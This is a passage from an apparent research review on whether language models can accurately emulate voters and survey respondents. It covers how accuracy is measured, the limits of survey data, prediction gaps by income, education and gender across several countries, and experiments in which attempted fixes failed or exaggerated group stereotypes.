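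A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, so their consistency isn't a strict ceiling on its accuracy either. Someone who randomly gives one of two answers 80% of the time will match their own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts the more common answer will be right 80% of the time.

The retest helps measure fairness because some groups may be more consistent than others. With interviews and survey answers, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups and the gap in people's own consistency were both 5.2 points, so the difference in accuracy may not come from the model. But correcting for consistency doesn't help voters whose answers are harder to predict, because a personal agent would still cast the wrong vote for them more often. Low consistency might also come from confusing questions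 rather than from voters changing their minds.

### The limits of survey data

All five measures use survey answers as the ground truth, and surveys reach some people much better than others. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panel members whom Pew sampled for a June 2026 survey took part. After accounting for people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it, the response rate was 3%. The survey's 1.8-point margin of error reflects random variation in who was sampled, but not any differences between people who respond and people who don't.

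Surveys miss some groups more than others. Park and colleagues wanted 10.6% of their participants to lack a high school degree but got 2.3%, or about 24 people. They also interviewed only in English. If a model is especially bad at emulating the people surveys miss, its accuracy score will not show it.

AI bots are a newer problem for surveys that pay a small amount to anyone who joins. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five bot accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month by answering these surveys, compared with $22 on a panel like Pew's. If bots have answered a survey, researchers who test a model against its results are partly comparing that model with other AI models.

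Reported votes can also be skewed toward one candidate. If 5% of a group falsely claim to have voted for the winner, a model that reproduces the group's real votes perfectly will appear to be off by 5 points.

Even honest respondents may not resemble the electorate. Pollsters usually give more weight to people from groups that their sample under-represents, but Qi and colleagues did not, so their results describe the respondents rather than American voters. The two groups can differ a lot. GPT-3's estimate of Donald Trump's 2020 support was about 6 points above what the survey respondents reported, but close to the 47% he won nationally. The match could be a coincidence, since GPT-3 was emulating those particular respondents.

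For people who did not vote, there is no reported vote to compare with at all.

A model can also do well without working from the profiles. Figures on how each group voted in past elections are widely available, and Qi and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised them in training. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report from the polling firm Verasight, found that simulated answers were close on heavily polled questions but off by up to 12.8 points on newer ones.

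Peng and colleagues raised doubts about the interview project. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which partly answers those doubts. But three members of Park's team co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

### Checks that need little human data

Collecting enough human answers to test a model can cost as much as the survey the model was meant to replace. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two cheaper checks to run first.

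One is a check of logic. Researchers ask the model to rate a statement as a man would, as a woman would and as the average person would. If the men's average is 2 out of 6 and the women's is 4, the average for everyone cannot be 5. In symbols,

overall average = q × men's average + (1 − q) × women's average

where q is the proportion of men and must lie between 0 and 1. The weak version of the test requires a possible q for most statements. The strong version requires the same q for all statements on a topic. Suppose men rate one statement 2, women rate it 4 and the overall average is 3. On another statement, the figures are 1, 5 and 4.6. Both averages are possible, but one implies that half the population are men and the other that only a tenth are.

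To test this, Neumann and colleagues had models rate how much claims about abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ people could harm specific groups. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed the weak test when it required the ratings to be possible averages for 80% of the claims. Only 19 fitted any fixed population. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which are far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

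The other check compares the model's answers with what people already know. Men and women should not disagree about whether "A circle is round" is harmful, but research suggests they will disagree about claims on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. For instance, GPT-4.1 produced a small gender gap on the trivial statements, while GPT-4 produced no clear gap on abortion. Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 human ratings. Compared with these ratings, models with large gender gaps in the obvious cases tended to exaggerate the differences between men and women, and models with small gaps tended to understate them, so this easy check gave useful warning of both errors.

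These checks can rule a model out, but they can't show that it represents anyone correctly. If real men would rate a claim 4 and real women 5, a model that predicts 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 overall is logically consistent but wrong about both groups. A model can also pass one check and do badly on the other. After training on 40 claims with human ratings, GPT-3.5 met all the expectations about gender differences, but its pass rate on the weak logic test fell from 44% to 19%.

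Relying on experts' expectations is riskier for minorities, because experts who know little about a small group may expect a stereotype, and a model that reproduces it would pass. The main tests by Neumann and colleagues covered only men and women, so they give no direct evidence about how the models emulate members of racial minorities or poor people.

*Validating language models as study participants*, an article on a Columbia University statistics blog, sets a higher standard for replacing human answers with a model's. Researchers should either show that the conditions for valid conclusions hold or correct their final analysis for the model's bias. To estimate that bias for a minority group, they would normally need answers from some of its members.

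## Which voters are predicted less accurately

Language models tend to predict the answers of poorer and less educated people less accurately than those of richer and more educated people. Researchers have found gaps like this in the United States, Chile and China, although not for every question or model. There is much less evidence on race, and the results for age and political ideology conflict.

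### Digital twins of Americans

The broadest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested digital twins in 19 studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news story or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main performance measures in advance, so they could not pick the most favorable ones afterwards. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

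Most of the questions used rating scales, so accuracy here means closeness, not exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the answers differ by one step out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

The twins scored 0.748, barely higher than demographic profiles did. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. A general idea of how people respond therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over chance.

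Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographic characteristics, then varied one characteristic at a time to help separate the effect of education, for example, from that of income.

The paper shows these gaps in charts but does not state their size in the text. It also does not discuss race, although race was one of the 14 demographic facts. The analysis was not planned in advance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the gaps than for how much they matter.

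The advantage for moderates may partly come from the measure. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that always answers 4 gets an accuracy score of 1 for a person who also answers 4, but 0.5 for a person who answers 7. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of the outcomes. If people with strong political views give more extreme answers, their twins will score worse even if the model represents their views just as well.

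### Votes and opinions in Chile and the United States

Studies of votes avoid this problem because a predicted vote is either right or wrong. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) compared predictions for Chile and the United States. They used a Chilean public opinion survey from late 2022 and the 2020 ANES, cutting the ANES from over 8,000 respondents to 660 to make the datasets comparable. The voter profiles included gender, age, region, social class, education, religion and political views. The table shows how often two of the language models and a random forest, a conventional statistical method, were right.

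| Question | Llama-13b | GPT-4 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential vote, 2020 | 88% | 85% | 92% |
| Chilean presidential vote, 2021 | 69% | 62% | 90% |
| Opinion on abortion, US | 61% | 61% | 70% |
| Opinion on abortion, Chile | 52% | 52% | 97% |
| Chilean constitutional referendum, 2022 | 65% | 67% | 92% |

Both language models are now several generations old. They were about 20 points less accurate for Chilean presidential votes than for American ones.

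Abeliuk and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of a correct prediction by Llama-13b, the best model overall, when the other characteristics stayed the same. In Chile, the odds were 40% lower for people with little education than for highly educated people, and about a third lower for older people than for young adults. The odds were also about a fifth lower for women than for men, and for religious people than for others. If a highly educated Chilean had a 65% chance of a correct prediction, an otherwise identical person with little education would have about a 53% chance.

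Some of these disadvantages depended on each other. When the researchers allowed for combinations of characteristics, the lower accuracy for women applied mainly to religious women. Secular women and religious men were predicted about as accurately as secular men. The effect of political identity also depended on education. Compared with having no political identity, being left-wing multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by nearly seven among highly educated Chileans, but by less than two among those with little education.

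In the American data, the odds of a correct prediction were about 40% lower for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes. Education and gender made no significant difference on their own. In both countries, the model predicted centrists less accurately than people on the left or right, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found for moderates. The difference may come from the tasks. In a two-candidate race, "right-wing" in a profile is nearly enough to predict the vote, but "centrist" is not. When people rate their opinions on a scale, the middle is the safest guess.

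The evidence on race is weaker than Abeliuk and colleagues suggest. They write in the abstract that race significantly affects accuracy in the United States, but their main regression shows no significant difference between white and non-white respondents. A disadvantage appears only for non-white women, when the regression combines race and gender. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

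This does not show that the model treats racial groups equally, because the researchers put everyone who was not white into one category. They also do not list race among the facts in the profiles, so the model may not have received that information.

### Low incomes in China

The largest gap in accuracy between income groups comes from China. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras) used language models to emulate 2,000 people who took an online survey of political values. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted their answers to one question, whether rich people deserve better medical care.

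| Model | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11% | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 57% | 42% |

People on low incomes made up 44% of the sample, so a few unusual respondents can't explain the gap. But the gap may be an extreme case. Weihong Qi and colleagues examined groups on this question because the models' overall results differed so much, and they do not discuss income gaps for the other four Chinese topics.

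Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for 99.9% of the low-income profiles. That answer happened to be a common one, so the model did well for poorer people and looks much fairer than the other models when judged by equal accuracy. But it represented almost none of the disagreement among poorer people.

### Elections in Europe

In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave three language models background information about 26,000 eligible voters and asked how each person would vote in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The predictions largely failed. Accuracy varied between countries and languages, and the models needed detailed information about people's attitudes to predict accurately. The researchers compared the predictions with official results, so the study tests vote totals more directly than individual votes.

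Results were more encouraging in the Czech Republic, where *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,880 adults with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of both. The models were given ten facts about each person, including their district, household income and interest in politics, and estimated how likely the person was to vote and to choose each party. The researchers added up these probabilities, and the totals came close to the official results of the 2021 parliamentary election.

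But that election took place at least two years before the models' training data ended, so the models could have learned the result from that data. Von der Heyde and colleagues asked about an election that had not yet happened, so the models could not have known its result. Neruda and colleagues do not claim that the models predict individuals' votes accurately.

A model can also predict the totals well while counting some respondents much more than others. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the newer models, gave 61% of the Czech respondents no chance of voting, so their party preferences did not affect its results.

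### Religious minorities in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) tested models on religion in Asia, using Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories. It compared the probability a model gave each possible answer with the share of people who chose that answer, rather than emulating individuals. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 95% on non-religious questions and 90% on religious ones.

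This difference depends on the measure. On two other measures of distance between a model's answers and people's, the models did about as well on religious questions as on the others, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones.

Shankar and colleagues also write that models misrepresent religious minorities in particular. Their figures for individual religions come from a stereotype test, in which a model chose whether a flattering or an unflattering scenario about a religious group was more plausible. For India, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the unflattering scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis. It tended to choose the flattering ones for Hindus, but also for Sikhs and Christians, who are minorities there too.

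A model that rates insults about Muslims as plausible might well predict Muslims' votes inaccurately, but this test can't show that it does. To find out, researchers would have to compare emulated and real answers separately for Muslims, Hindus and other groups.

### Too little text, or misleading text

The most common explanation for these gaps is training data. People with more education and money write more of the text that models learn from, so the models learn more about them. Peng and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but speculative, and they did not test it.

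Neruda and colleagues' results suggest how a model could predict some voters less accurately than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from GPT-4.1's answers without a profile, and 0.252 away from the real people's answers. The twins stayed close to the model's default, so people whose views resemble that default will seem well understood. The paper cites earlier research in which models trained on human feedback came closest to the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

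A shortage of training text doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy. Abeliuk and colleagues found no significant disadvantage for Indigenous or rural Chileans, who probably wrote little of the model's training text. The result for Indigenous Chileans needs some caution, because the profiles don't seem to have mentioned Indigenous identity. The model may have treated them like other Chileans of the same age, education and politics, and its predictions may still have been accurate enough.

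In China, three of the models correctly predicted the answers of people on low incomes only 11% to 14% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, because the question had four possible answers. A lack of information alone can't explain results worse than chance, so these models must have associated poverty with an opinion that most poor respondents did not hold. More text about poor people would help only if it corrected that association, and text that repeated it could make the errors worse.

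*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* argues that critics are right to distrust simulated respondents, but that social bias, the usual explanation, is probably the wrong reason. Conflicting results on age give this some support. Llama-13b was less accurate for older Chileans, while GPT-3.5 was least accurate for voters aged 18 to 30 in *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024). If models simply represented one age group better than the others, their predictions should be least accurate for the same group more often.

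None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with more text by and about a particular group, and compare how well they predict that group's members.

### A country the model knows less about

Most research on emulated voters concerns the United States, and so does much of the text that models learn from. This skew in the training text may explain why models predict Chilean votes less accurately than American ones, and why results are uneven across Europe.

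Asking questions in the local language has had mixed results. It might help if the problem is that a model is unfamiliar with a country, because it could lead the model to draw on text written there. Shankar and colleagues report that for religious questions in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced one measure of Gemma 3's error from 0.47 to 0.32, but another only from 0.49 to 0.47. With Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, Chinese prompts lowered the first measure from 0.88 to 0.81, which is still a very poor match, since 1 is the worst possible score. Weihong Qi and colleagues found that Chinese prompts improved most models on the question about medical care, but not consistently on other topics.

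A model developed in a given country doesn't necessarily predict all of that country's voters accurately either. DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese company, but its predictions for Chinese people on low incomes were almost as inaccurate as those of the American models. A model can reflect a country's dominant views and still be inaccurate about the views of its poorer citizens.

### Answers that are hard for anyone to predict

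Some people's answers may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* attributes GPT-3.5's weaker results in Germany partly to coalition politics. A German voter may support a smaller party to influence which coalition governs, so ideology and party membership predict the vote less well than in the United States, where voters more often stick with their party.

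Abeliuk and colleagues included the random forest to test this explanation. If the forest also predicted a group's answers poorly, those answers would be hard to predict from the profiles by any method. In Chile, the forest predicted men's and women's answers about equally well, while Llama-13b did worse for women. The researchers conclude that Llama-13b is biased against women.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the random forest was tested on the same people it was trained on. A random forest can partly memorise its training data, and if it does, it will score well for nearly everyone, including people whose answers are hard to predict. This probably explains its 97% accuracy in predicting opinions on abortion in Chile, since a few facts about a person's background and politics rarely determine their view on abortion.

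Peng and colleagues used a sounder method, training a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers and testing it on other participants. Even when this model learned from 650 people and had all the information that the twins had, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well on this measure as a statistical model trained on 180 people. Much of the twins' weakness therefore seems to come from how little people's past answers reveal about new ones. But Peng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for separate groups, so we can't tell from it whether poorer people are harder to predict or whether the language model treats them worse.

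Park and colleagues compared groups in the retest described earlier, and unpredictability could explain the whole gap in accuracy between ideological groups. It can't explain the Chinese result, because an unpredictable group would lower a model's accuracy towards the level of random guessing, and the accuracy there was well below that level.

### Would more information about each person help?

If the gaps arise because profiles contain too little information, more detailed profiles should shrink them. Park and colleagues' interviews provide the best test. Before the 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, they used GPT-4o and compared several kinds of information about the same people. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among age groups and among income groups on the General Social Survey.

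| Information given to GPT-4o | Age groups | Gap | Income groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 54.3–60.9% | 6.5 points | 54.1–60.3% | 6.2 points |
| Survey answers | 63.7–66.8% | 3.1 points | 61.4–67.6% | 6.2 points |
| Two-hour interview | 64.2–68.7% | 4.6 points | 64.3–68.9% | 4.6 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 66.8–72.3% | 5.4 points | 64.4–70.8% | 6.4 points |

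Interviews made predictions more accurate for every age and income group. Predictions for the worst-predicted age group were more accurate with interviews than those for the best-predicted one had been with demographic facts. The gaps between these groups shrank by about a quarter to a third. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy further but didn't narrow the gaps, and the income gap was then slightly larger than with demographic facts alone. Differences between regions grew from 1.9 points with demographic facts to 2.8 with interviews.

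The poorest people were not always predicted least accurately. When predictions were based on interviews, accuracy was lowest for people who earned $175,000 to $199,999 and highest for people in the bracket just below. Neighbouring brackets are unlikely to differ that much, so the small number of people in each bracket probably explains part of the gap. The poorest group, with incomes under $25,000, was predicted least accurately only when GPT-4o worked from a short description of each person. It then predicted 54.2% of their answers correctly, compared with 61.4% for the best-predicted group.

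These results are hard to reconcile with those for the digital twins, whose accuracy barely improved with 500 extra answers. However, the twins were tested on entirely new experiments, while the General Social Survey covers broad attitudes that a long interview is more likely to touch on. Detailed information about a person may therefore help most when the new question resembles something they have already discussed. That seems realistic for an ordinary national election, but a vote on an unfamiliar local project would be harder to predict.

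Another option is to train the model on local data. Abeliuk and colleagues trained a version of Llama on two other Chilean surveys. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 71% for the presidential vote but fell by two points for both abortion and the referendum. The other two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, did no better than the original Llama on any Chilean question. This was one attempt with one old model, so better training methods might achieve more, but training on a few thousand local answers evidently does not reliably improve accuracy.

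Richer profiles also have to come from the people they describe. A city that lacks information about its poorest residents has to reach them before it can improve their profiles, and they may be the least likely to sit through a two-hour interview.

### Would better models help?

Larger models do emulate groups more accurately. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. The models had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score measures how much closer a prediction is to the real shares than an even split would be:

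score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction ÷ distance of an even split)

Suppose 70% of people answer yes and 30% no. Predicting an even split would be off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62% yes is off by 8 points, which is 60% less, so it scores 60. Hu and colleagues actually divide by the even split's average error across the whole dataset, because an even split is sometimes exactly right and dividing by its error would then mean dividing by zero. A score of 100 is perfect, and a negative score means the model did worse than the even split.

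The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Scores rose steadily with model size, but each further gain required multiplying the size again. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. It raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5.

Hu and colleagues then asked the five best models to predict the answers of particular groups instead of the whole population. The average score fell for every kind of group they report:

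| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the losses would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The averages also combine rich with poor and devout with secular voters, so they do not show which of these groups the models predicted less accurately.

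Models that scored higher overall did not lose fewer points when they had to emulate particular groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score but lost 3.1 points, while DeepSeek-V3 scored lower and lost only 1.3. Claude lost 4.6 points when it had extra time to reason. Improving general ability may therefore raise the average score without helping models distinguish between groups.

Peng and colleagues also found that none of the other models they tested in their digital twin studies, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did significantly better than GPT-4.1. They did not report how the gaps between education or income groups varied by model.

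Claude Opus 5.5 is the newest model tested in any of these studies. In Park and colleagues' revision, it was roughly four points more accurate than GPT-4o when given only demographic facts, but barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. There appear to be no published comparisons of accuracy by race, income or education for the strongest models of December 2026.

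## Exaggerated differences between groups and lost variety within them

An emulated electorate can both exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the variety within them. When voters choose between two candidates, these are usually the same error, and it is the most consistent error that researchers have found in emulated votes.

### Why one distortion brings the other

Statisticians measure disagreement by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a whole electorate splits exactly into two parts:

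total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between-group part depends on how far each group's average lies from the overall average. The within-group part is the average variance inside the groups, weighted by group size. If a share p of voters chooses one of two candidates, the total variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when voters split evenly.

Suppose half the voters are women, and 55% of women and 45% of men vote Democratic. Each group is 5 points away from the overall share of 50%, so the between-group variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is only 1% of the total variance. The other 99% is disagreement among women and among men. The table shows what happens when a model gives gender too much weight but still gets the overall result right.

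| | Women voting Democratic | Men voting Democratic | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 55% | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 1% |
| Gap tripled | 65% | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 9% |
| Gender decides every vote | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

Tripling the gap multiplies the between-group variance by nine. The total variance stays at 0.25 as long as the overall result stays at 50%, so the within-group variance shrinks by as much as the between-group variance grows. In the second row, ten of every hundred women have changed from Republican to Democrat and ten of every hundred men from Democrat to Republican, so the voters who lose representation are those who don't fit their group's stereotype.

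This strict link holds only when a vote has two options and the model gets the overall result right. When people rate something from 0 to 100, the total variance can change too, so a model can make the members of a group more alike without exaggerating the differences between groups. Studies of opinions therefore have to measure both the variation within groups and the differences between them.

### Three American elections

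The most detailed evidence on votes comes from the October 2026 study by Qi and colleagues. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to emulate 3,793 respondents from the 2012 ANES, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. The voter profiles left out party identification, which would have made the task much easier.

The models did well on the usual measures. In 2020, the emulated vote matched the reported vote for about 85% of respondents with Claude and 86% with Llama. Claude's overall Democratic share was off by at most 3.1 points in all three elections. But the errors for some large groups were much bigger. In the table, a negative number means the emulated Democratic share was too low.

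| Model and election | Men | Voters with at most a high school education |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | −8.5 points | −4.7 points |
| Claude, 2016 | −9.4 points | −7.6 points |
| Claude, 2020 | −10.6 points | −10.8 points |
| Llama, 2012 | −12.0 points | −11.0 points |
| Llama, 2016 | −13.7 points | −16.2 points |
| Llama, 2020 | −2.7 points | −6.3 points |

Claude also made women too Democratic, by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points in the three elections. In 2020, its errors for men and women added up to about 14 points, which turned a real gender gap of roughly 5.5 points into one of nearly 20. Across the three elections, the emulated gap was about three times the real one with Claude and between 2.3 and 3 times with Llama.

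The errors for racial groups were less regular. The largest, described earlier, was almost 14 points for the 89 Native American voters in 2020. Both models were within 1 point for Black voters that year, but Claude made White voters 4.1 points too Republican, and Llama made Asian American and Pacific Islander voters 7.8 points too Democratic. In 2016, none of Claude's errors for racial groups was statistically significant. Llama made most racial groups too Republican in 2012 and 2016, but it overstated Republican support overall in those years.

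The most consistent errors, then, were for men and voters with little education, rather than for racial minorities. They appeared in every election and with both models. Men are hardly disadvantaged in politics, but voters with little education are, and the model underestimated their Democratic vote each time. A fairness check based only on race would have missed these errors.

### What each label does to the prediction

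To find the source of the errors, Qi and colleagues gave the models profiles containing only one fact, such as "woman". They repeated each profile 20 times, alternating the order of the candidates. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times for every group. The table compares the gap amplification from these single-fact profiles with that from full profiles in the 2020 data. A value of 1 means that the model reproduces the real differences.

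| Label | Claude, label only | Claude, full profile | Llama, label only | Llama, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 18.1 | 3.58 | 11.8 | 2.34 |
| Education | 4.8 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

Claude's amplification of 18.1 is about as high as possible. Claude assigned every woman to the Democrat and every man to the Republican, which turned a gap of 5.5 points into one of 100. A model that must name one candidate for a whole group can only give an all-or-nothing answer, but that doesn't explain why Claude chose Trump for men. Roughly 59% of the survey's voters chose Biden in 2020, and with such a small gender gap, most of the men must have chosen him too, so the best single guess for men was "Biden". Llama declined to answer half of the gender-only questions, including 14 of the 20 about a man.

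A full profile reduces the stereotype's effect on the answer, because ideology and the other facts also influence it. This brought the differences by race close to their real size, but not the differences by gender.

The researchers then removed one fact at a time from the full profile. Without gender, the largest gender error fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points with Claude and from 4.9 to 3.8 with Llama. Without education, Claude's largest education error fell from 10.9 to 3.9 points, while Llama's errors did not change significantly. Removing race instead raised the average error across racial groups, from 4.3 to 6.1 points with Claude and from 4.9 to 6.9 with Llama. Claude's estimate for Black voters had been almost exactly right, but without race in the profile it was 18.5 points too Republican. None of these removals significantly lowered individual accuracy.

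The difference between race and gender depends on how well the rest of the profile already predicts a person's vote. Many Black Americans who call themselves moderate or conservative still vote Democratic, so their ideology, age and education alone are a misleading guide to their vote. Knowing their race therefore improves the prediction, and both models gave race about the right weight.

Gender adds much less. When the profile left gender out, Claude's emulated gender gap was still 1.3 times the real one, so the other facts, probably ideology above all, were already enough to produce the whole difference between men and women. When the profile included gender, the model counted that difference again and added a stereotype.

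Hiding every protected characteristic would have worsened the representation of Black voters, but including every available fact worsened that of men and less educated voters, so neither policy is safe. The right characteristics to include may also depend on the rest of the profile. For example, if profiles included each voter's party, the model might rely less on race.

### Cures that failed

Asking the model several times is the most obvious remedy, and it would work if the errors were random. Let δ be the chance that one run gets a voter wrong, and suppose that this chance is below one half and that the runs are independent. Qi and colleagues show that the majority of K runs is then wrong with a probability of at most

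e^(−2K(½ − δ)²)

which falls towards zero as K grows. For five runs with a 15% chance of error each, the exact figure is 2.7%, so accuracy would rise from 85% to about 97%. In the 2020 data it rose from 84.7% to 84.8% with Claude and from 85.1% to 85.8% with Llama. The errors were clearly not random.

Another option is to average the runs instead of taking the majority. If a voter gets "Democrat" in three runs out of five, the group's Democratic total goes up by 0.6 of a vote instead of a whole one. The researchers state as a lemma that if every run gets a group's share wrong by at most ε, the average of the runs is also wrong by at most ε. This is because the error of the average is the average of the errors, which can't exceed the largest error in size. If three runs miss by +4, −2 and +6 points, their average misses by about +2.7.

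Majority voting has no such guarantee. In the earlier 60% example, it produced an error of 40 points, while averaging produced none. This hardly mattered in practice, since majority voting did worse than the worst single run for only one of 46 groups, and Llama's gender gap was almost the same under both methods. The lemma is also of little use when all the runs share the same bias. If they miss by +10, +11 and +12 points, their average still misses by +11.

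The researchers also tried a fairness instruction, which told the models to consider individual factors such as ideology and to avoid systematically under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. With Claude, the instruction roughly doubled the worst racial error in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points for Native American voters. In 2012, the worst racial error rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points. Claude's accuracy in 2020 rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. With Llama, the instruction made no significant difference to the worst racial error.

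The results probably got worse because of the instruction's wording, which implies that each racial group has a shared preference and so could lead the model to put more weight on race. Claude already overestimated how many Native American voters were Democrats, and the instruction increased that overestimate.

A longer version of the instruction asked about the individual in one part and, in another, asked the model to consider the community without overriding the individual evidence. This helped Llama in 2012 and 2016. Its largest gender error in 2012, for instance, fell from 12.7 to 5.4 points. But Llama's predictions had been too Republican overall in those years, and the longer instruction made them more Democratic for every group rather than correcting particular groups. In 2020, when Llama had no large overall bias, the longer instruction had no significant effect. Claude exaggerated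 the gender gap to between 2.6 and 3.6 times its real size under either instruction.

In the last experiment, Qi and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations. They could do this only with Llama, because Meta publishes its internal workings. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The researchers recorded these numbers at the middle layer for 100 White voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, and found the direction of change that best separated the two samples. They then shifted the numbers for every 2020 voter in that direction.

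This changed 367 votes, 315 of them from Republican to Democratic. The overall error grew from 1.4 to 6.6 points, the largest gender error rose from 5.2 to 10.1, and the worst racial error did not improve. At four times the strength, 99% of the voters became Democrats. The direction captured a voter's race rather than the model's error in predicting that voter's choice, and the researchers applied it to everyone, including White voters. They suggest it would be better to compare voters of the same group whom the model predicts correctly and incorrectly, but they have not tried this.

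All of these remedies except repeated runs and averaging targeted race, but the most consistent errors involved gender and education. An instruction about gender might still reduce the gender gap. The study shows, however, that telling a model to be fair can make it less fair, and that researchers would have to check each group to notice.

### The same pattern in other studies

Earlier research also found exaggerated gaps. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to emulate American voters with three increasingly elaborate methods. In the last, the model first guessed each person's ideology and then used that guess to predict their vote. Across 21 states in the 2020 election, the average error fell from 22.8 points with the simplest method to 5.2 with the last. Although the totals became more accurate,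 models still exaggerated the voting patterns linked to gender, race and education, and ideology predicted the emulated votes better than it predicts real ones.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found both distortions in feelings about political opponents. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, the profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages were close to the real ones, but the emulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. The emulated Republicans' ratings were also too extreme, especially those of Black Republicans.

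The researchers calculated how relying on ChatGPT's answers would affect the sample size chosen for a survey. In the 2012 ANES, people rated their own party an average of 47.4 points higher than the other one. By 2016–2020, that gap had grown by 7.8 points among real respondents, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in ChatGPT's answers, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. Because ChatGPT's answers showed a larger change and less variation between people, they implied that 16 respondents would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the growth in hostility, when a survey of real people would need 129.

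They also estimated how each characteristic, such as age or education, was related to the ratings, holding the others constant. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the emulated and the real data, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The estimates for political ideology were the most reliable, while those for several other characteristics were often misleading. An emulated sample may therefore be a poor guide to how a minority differs from other people with the same politics.

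One of their further tests suggests a possible cause. ChatGPT's answers were less polarised when the profile said "I am" instead of "You are", although they were less accurate overall. Earlier research had found that people exaggerate how polarised other people's attitudes are, and a model that has learned from what people write about their opponents may have learned this exaggeration.

The July 2026 study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured stereotyping on a much wider range of topics. It covered ten questions from an American social survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explained, as in the last column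 of the gender example above. Statisticians call this share eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups ÷ total variance

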